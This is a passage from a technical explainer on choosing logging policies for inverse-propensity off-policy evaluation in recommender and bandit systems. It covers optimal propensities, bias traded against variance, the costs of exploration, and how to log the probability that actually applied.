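| Both | Proportional to π√q | 0.12, 0.26, 0.62 | 0.185 |

The first result has a short proof. For a given logging policy, the variance is highest when the target policy always takes a single action, and it then equals q/π0 − q². If the action's propensity is one half or less, this is highest at q = 1, where it equals 1/π0 − 1, which is at least 1. If the propensity is above one half, the variance is always below 1. With two or more actions, the smallest propensity is at most one half, so it determines the worst case. Uniform logging makes the smallest propensity as large as possible and therefore minimizes the worst-case variance, which is 99 under the site's production policy and 2 under uniform logging.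 With K actions, the worst-case variance under uniform logging is K − 1, so even the lowest achievable worst case is large when K is large.

If the designer knows the rewards, the best logging policy makes q/π0 − q² equal to the same constant c for all actions. On the news page, c is 0.60. If the designer knows only the target policy, logging with it keeps the variance at or below 0.25 for any click rates. Under every other logging policy, the variance exceeds 0.25 for some click rates.

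The last result follows from the variance formula:

1. Under positivity, only Σ_a π(a|x)² q(x,a)/π0(a|x) depends on the logging policy.
2. Adding a little probability to an action reduces this sum at the rate π²q/π0².
3. At the minimum, that rate is the same for every action. Otherwise, moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate would reduce the sum further.
4. Therefore **π0(a|x) is proportional to π(a|x)√q(x,a)**.

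With one context, the lowest variance is (Σ_a π√q)² − V(π)², or 0.264 − 0.078 = 0.185 in the example. This design needs about 8% fewer records than running the target policy and gets more clicks while collecting them, 0.31 per visit instead of 0.28. Douglas and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher, and its reward never lower, than under the target policy. If the target policy picks only one action in each context, the best design is to run it.

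The square root of the click rate appears because a record without a click adds nothing to the IPS sum, so the large errors come from clicks with large weights. For other rewards, the mean squared reward replaces the click rate q, so the best design depends on how the engineers code the rewards. If they code no click as −1 and a click as 0, the best probabilities on the news page are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.46.

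### Rough estimates and several targets

Engineers who knew the click rates exactly could calculate the target policy's value without a log, so the formula is useful only if it works with rough estimates. Suppose they estimate C's click rate at 0.01 when it is actually 0.40. They would show C to 20% of visitors, and the variance would be 0.47, which is worse than with uniform logging but far better than the original 10.13. If they estimated C's click rate at exactly zero, they would never show C and could not discover their mistake from the log.

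Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each estimate part of the way towards the average estimate for that context. They set the fraction at 1 − Cov(q̂, r)/Var(q̂), calculated on records not used to fit the reward model. The fraction is near 0 if the predictions track the rewards closely and near 1 if they are mostly noise. In the example, moving the estimates halfway to their average reduces the variance from 0.47 to 0.24. In their simulations, designs based on the adjusted estimates were better than running the target policy at every noise level shown, while designs based on the raw estimates were sometimes worse.

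One log may also be used to evaluate several target policies. The design that minimizes the average error replaces π with the square root of the average of π² across these policies. If the engineers give equal weight to evaluating the target policy and "always show B", they would show A to 7% of visitors, B to 55% and C to 37%.

Comparing a new policy with the current one requires another design. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) note in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* that running the target policy is not always the best way to make this comparison. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, weight each reward by the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the logged action, divided by its propensity. The best logging probability for an action is proportional to the absolute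 value of that difference times the root mean square of the reward, or of the reward minus its prediction if one is used.

The best logging probabilities for comparing the news site's production and target policies without a prediction are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50. A now matters because the production policy shows it often. With these probabilities, the variance per visit is 0.36. An ordinary A/B test, which gives each policy half of the visitors and subtracts one average click rate from the other, has a variance of 0.60. Applying the weights to the data from that test reduces its variance to 0.48.

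Gupta and Maji ran simulations with 25 to 75 actions and a true difference of about 0.005 between the policies. Their best design, which also used a reward model, needed 39% to 51% as much traffic as the weighted A/B test to be equally accurate. They chose actions uniformly at random 5% of the time, in case the model underestimated the uncertainty about some action. But the designs relied on an earlier log of at least 10,000 records with uniformly random actions, as many records as in the largest test. The saving in traffic therefore assumes that a site already has such data.

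### Ten thousand actions

The choice of logging policy matters most when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a site with 10,000 items and a target policy that picked uniformly among the ten best. One logging policy picked uniformly among all 10,000 items. The other, called personalised, picked uniformly among the ten items that ranked highest on click-rate estimates containing random errors. Evaluating the target policy with 1,000 records from the personalised policy was about as accurate as using 100,000 records from the uniform one.

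In a uniform log of 1,000 records, on average only one record shows an item that the target policy would pick. Most logs therefore give an estimate of zero, and a single click gives an estimate of 1. But the personalised policy doesn't guarantee positivity, because a noisy ranking can leave out some of the target's ten items, which makes the estimate too low however large the log is. The experiment is good evidence for concentrating the log on relevant actions, but a real design would also need to cover actions the ranking might have missed.

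The experiments also included simpler logging policies that a company could deploy more easily. The target policy picked uniformly among the 200 best items. Top-k logging, which picks uniformly among the k items with the highest estimated click rates, worked best with k = 181 in logs of 1,000 records and k = 249 in logs of 100,000. Picking each item with probability proportional to a power of its estimated click rate did almost as well, especially in the larger logs. The best softmax policy had about 50 times the mean squared error of the best top-k policy. Softmax gives some probability even to items that nobody would click on, and in a huge catalogue those small probabilities add up.

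### When leaving an action out reduces the error

In the smaller logs, the best k was below 200, so the best top-k policy left out some of the target's items. This can reduce the mean squared error because a rarely shown item may add more variance than its omission adds bias. Douglas and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an action is worth including:

π0(a|x) > 1 / ( q(x,a) · (n P(x) + 1) ),

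where n is the number of records and P(x) is the probability of the context. Leaving the action out adds at least (P(x) π q)² to the squared bias. Including it adds at most (P(x)/n) · (π²q/π0 − π²q²) to the variance. The condition says that the first quantity is larger than the second.

For article C, with a propensity of 0.01 and a click rate of 0.40, the condition holds from 250 visits onward. This is almost exact, since comparing the errors directly gives a threshold of 249 visits. With 1,000 equally common kinds of visitor, the site would need about 249,000 visits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an action that fails it may still be worth including. It also treats the other propensities as fixed, although any probability given to a new action must be taken from the others.

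Their most extreme example has ten actions and a log with a single record. Uniform logging has a worst-case mean squared error of 9, while always taking the same action has a worst case of 1. With more than nine records, uniform logging has the lower worst-case error.

Even so, Douglas and colleagues require positivity in their main analysis. Variance shrinks as the log grows but bias does not, so the best set of actions to leave out depends on the sample size and other things the designer may not control. A design can also produce a low error while collecting no information about the target policy. If a site logs only actions that the target policy never takes, IPS always returns zero. On the news page, that estimate is off by 0.28, which is less than the typical error of 0.318 for IPS with 100 visits under the production policy. In the simulations, no top-k policy did better than the best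 design that satisfied positivity.

Leaving C out is rarely the best response to a propensity of 0.01 when the logging probabilities can still be chosen. With a propensity of 0.05, C meets the condition at 50 or more visits.

### The costs and limits of exploration

Mixing a share ε of a wider policy into the production policy lowers expected reward by ε times the difference between the two policies' values. If the production policy gets 5 clicks per 100 visits and random choice gets 3, then ε = 33% loses about 0.7 clicks per 100 visits. The loss can be small in practice. Bing randomised its ad reserves without a significant change in clicks or revenue. In a two-week test on one part of the page, MSN's service got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering, even with exploration included.

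Algorithms that try to minimize lost reward soon concentrate on a few promising actions, which can make their logs less useful for evaluating other policies. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) used logs from several such algorithms to evaluate a policy that picks actions uniformly. Logs from the more efficient algorithms gave poor estimates, while epsilon-greedy logs gave better ones, particularly on larger data sets.

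Some actions should keep a probability of zero. A hospital should not give penicillin to patients with a known allergy to complete its log, and the weak form of positivity does not require this if the target policy never does it. If a proposed policy would take such an action, the hospital should change the policy. A minimum probability should therefore apply only to actions that are acceptable in that context. Zhu and Kveton's guarantee does not replace this restriction, because it covers only the average reward and does not protect individual patients from harmful actions.

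Exploring a very large catalogue may be impossible. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical site with about a million items, 1,000 kinds of visitor and a billion records. The site shows each kind of visitor its preferred item 99% of the time and a uniformly random item otherwise. Each kind of visitor then has about 10,000 exploratory records spread over a million items, so most items appear once or not at all for that kind of visitor. If one of those records has a click, IPS estimates that always showing that item to that kind of visitor would earn 100 clicks per visit.

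They conclude that IPS is not viable in production and argue for simulated users instead. Their example is convincing for uniform exploration of a whole catalogue, but less so for a service like MSN's, which chose among tens of articles that editors had already selected. Limiting exploration to a short list makes the weights manageable, but the log can be used to evaluate only policies that choose from that list.

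### Recording the probability that applied

A careful design is wasted if the log contains the wrong propensities. The system should record the context, the action and its probability when it makes the decision, because all three may be impossible to reconstruct later. MSN's service, which updated its model every five minutes, also stored the model's identifier and generated its random choices from a recorded key, so engineers could reproduce any decision.

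Steps after the system's choice can change what the user sees. MSN's editors sometimes overrode the system by locking an article in place. A typical log would then record the editors' article with the probability of the article the system chose. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error by overriding 10% of the actions in a day's training data. The trained policy's estimated performance then differed by a factor of three from its performance on sound test data. With correct data, the two always agreed to within 5%.

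Engineers can avoid the error in two ways. The first is to record the system's own choice and its probability, even when the user saw something else. They can then use the log to evaluate new policies for that step, as long as the later overrides keep working in the same way. The second is to record what the user saw, with its final probability after every filter and override.

Logging the article shown with the model's original probability causes bias if a later rule can change the model's pick. Suppose the news site's model picks C with probability 0.05, but a rule then replaces C with A in a random half of those cases. Visitors see C with probability 0.025, so C's weight should be 20. If the log keeps the model's 0.05, the weight is 10, and the IPS estimate converges to 0.18 instead of 0.28.

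Final probabilities are harder to calculate for rankings. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation for Learning to Rank with Business Rules*, Jakimov, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) use a system that randomises by drawing one of a limited number of known rearrangements of the list. They apply the business rules to every possible rearrangement, then add up the probabilities of those that put an item in a given position to get its final probability of appearing there. In a simulation where a rule moved an irrelevant item to the top of the list 95% of the time, the original propensities gave biased estimates and the corrected ones recovered the true click rate.

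If the rule had always applied, no other item could have appeared at the top, and no correction would have restored positivity. Jakimov and colleagues suggest applying such rules with high probability instead of certainty. If the rule applies 95% of the time, other items still appear at the top, but their weights there are 20 times as large as without the rule. That may be acceptable for a promotion, but a rule that protects children should always apply, and every blocked item should then be logged with a probability of zero. If the log contains the final probability of every action, including the zeros, an analyst can calculate the support divergence directly instead of inferring it from the average weight.
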